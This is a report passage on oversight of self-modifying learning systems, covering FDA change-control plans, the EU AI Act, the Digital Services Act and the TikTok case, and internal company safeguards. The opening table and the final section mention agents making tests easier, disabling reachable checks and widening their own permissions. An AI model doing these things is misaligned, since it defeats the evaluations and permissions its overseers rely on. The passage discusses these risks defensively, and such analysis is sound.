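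| Ability | Fixed procedure | Fixed outer loop | Agent-edited procedure | Self-referential system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | People know the kind of change, but often not its effects (evidence) | People know the range of possible procedures, but not which will win (evidence) | People know which files can change, but little about the next edit (argument) | Past edits are a weaker guide, because the editor changes too (argument) |
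| Inspect | The procedure is readable and the parameters are not (evidence) | It depends on the result: Lion is a short formula, while DiscoRL's rule has 750,000 weights (evidence) | Each edit is short, but people review a smaller share as output grows (evidence, mostly from ordinary software) | Reviewers must also understand changes to the editor (argument) |
| Test | Results go out of date, but people can repeat the same test and compare (evidence) | People can freeze the finished rule and try it on new tasks (evidence) | Tests can miss lost safeguards, and an edit can make the test easier (evidence) | The system may also disable a check that it can reach (evidence, from isolated cases) |
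| Correct | Remove the bad data and train again (argument) | Restore an earlier rule and retrain whatever learned from the faulty one (argument) | Repairing an early version works better than patching the failed one (evidence, from one study of agents) | Later edits may undo the repair or weaken the response to it (argument) |
| Stop | Freeze the parameters, and accept that a recommender gets stale (evidence) | Stop the outer loop, and the update rule stays as it is (evidence) | Switch off the agents and keep the last approved version (argument) | Stop the program from outside, provided it can't change its own permissions (argument) |

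## How changes to learning systems are reviewed and approved

A regulator, like a learning system's owners, has to judge the system by tests of one version, and the system then changes. Requiring a new approval for every retraining would keep faulty models in use while their makers waited, but if no change needed approval, the original approval would soon describe a product that no longer exists. For some systems, the United States and the European Union both have the maker declare the changes it expects, and require a new review only for other important changes.

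### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices, including many kinds of software, can go on sale. A *locked* algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases an update, while an *adaptive* one keeps changing in use. As Healthcare Dive reports, an FDA official told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

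Locked devices get updates too, and a maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The agency's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan contain three things:

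- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a maker with an authorised plan doesn't have to submit a new application for each change the plan covers.

The FDA's 2024 edition has the same three parts and gives examples of hypothetical devices. One is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan requires false alarms to fall significantly and allows only a slight drop in *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies that the software detects.

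The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies, the plan allows a drop of at most 2 percentage points, and the retrained model detects 89.5% in tests. If the tests included 400 emergencies, the true figure could be as low as 87.0% (a one-sided 95% limit). That is below the 88% minimum, so the change fails. With 4,000 emergencies, the limit is 88.7%, which meets the minimum. If false alarms have also fallen enough, the maker can release the new version without another application.

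Now suppose retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's stated uses. That change is outside the plan, which has no method for testing such predictions, so the maker has to apply again.

The FDA's other examples include these:

| Device | Change | Inside the plan? |
|---|---|---|
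| Skin-lesion software | Runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Yes |
| Skin-lesion software | Uses images from a heat-sensing camera | No, the plan doesn't mention such cameras |
| Skin-lesion software | Gives its analysis to patients instead of doctors | No, this brings risks that the plan doesn't address |
| Ventilator software | Retrained for patients with a particular disorder and tested as planned | Yes |
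| Ventilator software | Same retraining, but with different reference answers from those in the plan | No, the maker didn't follow the plan |

The FDA's decision depends on whether the maker described a change beforehand and can test it, not on whether the change affects parameters or the learning procedure. The monitor that learned to predict instability had changed only its parameters, but its new use fell outside the plan. A plan can include changes to a network's layers or training hyperparameters, provided the maker justifies each one.

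The FDA is stricter about changes to the test itself. The change to the ventilator software fell outside its plan because the maker changed what counted as a correct answer, and a maker generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan. The plan therefore works much like the two-part safeguard of a validation margin and a capacity cap, with the system unable to change either part.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with the original as well as with the version before it. If updates were compared only with the previous version, and each could lose 1 percentage point of sensitivity, ten updates could lose 10 points without any of them failing. Limiting the loss relative to the original prevents this.

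Some of this would suit a system like Netflix's daily training, in which the same code processes new data and the result could be released if it passed a fixed test. The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that makers set limits on them. But it also recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, and nobody could list in advance the edits that agents like YouTube's will write. A maker could still use an agent to find an improvement in the laboratory and then apply for authorisation of the result.

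The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before releasing such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

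A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, has a separate rule for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, on the European Commission's website, adds that the provider must also have assessed them. It gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

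Article 15(4) of the Act also covers feedback loops. The provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose men and women are equally likely to respond to an engineering vacancy, but a recommender of job advertisements starts by estimating that women are less likely to. It then shows women few of these advertisements, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. Showing some advertisements at random would help, as showing some artwork at random does for Netflix. Because the article concerns biased outputs, it fits this case better than the case of the simulated news recommender that changed its readers' interests.

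Targeted job advertising is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but recommending films is not, so Netflix's recommender has none of these duties.

None of them is in force yet for anyone else either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so redesigning an old system could bring it under the Act, while only retraining it might not.

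### Whether an agent's edit would count as foreseen

The Act has no specific rule for AI agents that edit training code, so whether an agent's edit counts as a predetermined change probably depends on how narrow a range the provider declares. For example, a recruitment system's agent might be allowed to set the step size anywhere between 0.001 and 0.01 in a fixed update formula. Before release, the provider can train models with several values from that range, test them and document the results. A later change within that range looks predetermined, even though an agent makes it.

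Several such ranges are harder to assess than one, because settings that are safe separately may not be safe together, and five settings with only three values each give 243 combinations. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess how each planned change affects the others and the combined effect of all of them. Providers in the EU would be wise to do the same.

If the agent may write any update rule in a particular file, the provider has declared where the change will happen but not what it will be. A provider could object that the Act clearly lets a model's parameters change, though nobody can predetermine those either, and that in both cases the provider has declared a process with a test at the end. Recital 128 gives this objection some support, since it includes changes to "the algorithm" among those a provider can determine in advance.

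A provider with a fixed update formula can run it on many kinds of data before release and assess how the system learns. If an agent later replaces the formula, it replaces what the provider assessed. A narrow range of changes would therefore probably count as foreseen, but the freedom to write any rule probably would not.

An unforeseen edit is a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider could therefore test the system after each edit and show that it still meets the requirements. It is unclear how much proof the provider needs. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, whereas Recital 128 covers changes that "may affect" it, which could include any untested edit.

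### Recommenders under the Digital Services Act

The EU's main rules for recommenders are in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Online platforms, apart from small ones, must explain the *main parameters* of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. Here, "main parameters" means the most significant criteria for choosing what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance, not the numbers inside a model.

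Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them as very large:

- They must assess risks to matters such as users' health and fundamental rights at least once a year, and before launching a function that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take measures to reduce the risks.
- They must pay for a yearly independent audit.
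- If the Commission or the responsible national regulator asks, they must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms.
- They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

Netflix almost certainly falls outside all these duties, despite its size. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it public at their request, and Netflix's members don't upload the films. A separate EU law requires on-demand services to give European works prominence, which limits what Netflix can show but not how its recommender learns. YouTube has these duties because the Commission designated it a very large online platform in 2023.

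The DSA doesn't require approval before each change. At about 100 experiments a week, YouTube's agents could run 5,200 between yearly assessments. Few of these lead to a launch, and a launch that changes a measure by 0.2% would hardly count as a function with a critical effect. But many small launches could together change what people watch, and the company might not assess their combined effect until the end of the year. The disclosure duty also covers some edits better than others, because a new reward can make the published description of the main criteria wrong, while a new optimiser leaves those criteria unchanged.

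The European Commission's case against TikTok shows how the DSA applies to the design of a recommender. In November 2026, the Commission objected to a "rabbit hole effect" in the app's main feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type the feed shows, even when they concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or do enough to reduce it. The Commission had already objected to the app's autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026).

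According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than explicit choices, such as pressing the "not interested" button. Suppose a feed adds 1 point to a topic for every ten seconds of viewing and subtracts 5 points when the user presses the button. If a user watches two minutes of weight-loss videos and then presses it, the topic still has 12 − 5 = 7 points, so the feed will show more of these videos despite the user's choice.

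The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Retraining the same model on newer data would not achieve this, because the Commission objects to what the recommender learns from. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements about its platform. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

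In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. A ban on using viewing time as a reward would be harder to apply where agents edit the training code. At YouTube, agents can choose which rewards to keep based partly on long watches, so viewing time could still shape the recommender after engineers had removed it from the reward. The ban would also have to cover the rule for choosing which rewards to keep.

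### Change control inside a company

Most changes to recommenders go live without any regulator's approval, so companies have to catch the bad ones themselves. They do this mainly through four practices, each used at a different step: keeping old versions, testing changes on small groups first, protecting the evaluator and having people approve edits.

Keeping old versions makes correction possible. In its 2024 edition, the FDA asks makers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, and how they will track harmful events for each update. If a system rewrites its learning procedure, the company needs to save the training code, data, objective, evaluator and agent's instructions along with the model, because any of them could have caused the fault.

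Suppose version 40 was sound and engineers discover a fault in version 52. If the fault persisted in every version after it first appeared, they can find the version that introduced it in at most four tests by repeatedly testing a version near the middle of the remaining range. But if each test takes two weeks with real users, the search could take eight weeks, and the agents may have made hundreds of further edits by then. Restoring version 40 immediately is safer, but it discards every useful edit since and can't undo what the faulty version did to users. For example, people on X kept following the accounts they had found through its algorithmic feed, and their behaviour would carry that influence into the restored version's training data.

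Staged A/B tests limit the harm from a bad release by giving it to a small group first. How much they can detect depends on the size of the group. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

16 × (standard deviation/change)²

users. If the standard deviation of viewing time equals its average, detecting a 1% drop takes about 160,000 users per group, and a 0.1% drop takes 16 million. The first stage therefore catches serious failures, and small harms can pass through to everyone.

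The effect of changing the update rule can also depend on how long the new rule has been running. Adagrad's steps, for instance, can start out longer than those of RMSprop, which replaced it at YouTube, and end up shorter, so the result of a short test might not hold later. If the old and new versions train on pooled records, the new one learns mostly from what users did under the old one. Engineers therefore need to let a new learning procedure train for a while on data from its own users before judging it.

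Keeping the evaluator outside the editable code protects the selection step. The FDA's equivalent is to keep test data separate from training data and generally collect the two at different hospitals or clinics. A company can let the agent submit a finished model but not read the test cases or write to the record of scores. The evaluator should also calculate the score itself rather than accept one from the training code. Otherwise, an edit like RecEvolve's smaller batch can make the test easier without changing the evaluator. Even a well-protected evaluator can't detect problems it doesn't measure, such as whether the edited system will still learn from corrections.

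Human approval protects the release because an edit can't go live until someone accepts responsibility for it. It works best when reviewers can predict what the edit will do, and it becomes less effective as the number of edits grows. A company could save reviewers' time by approving a range of routine changes in advance, much as the FDA approves a plan for future changes. An agent could then change a step size within tested limits without asking, while a new reward would need a person's approval and a full test. Kuaishou's list of approved parameters is a step in this direction. Agents must not be able to edit the list itself, or an agent could widen its own permissions with a change that looks routine.
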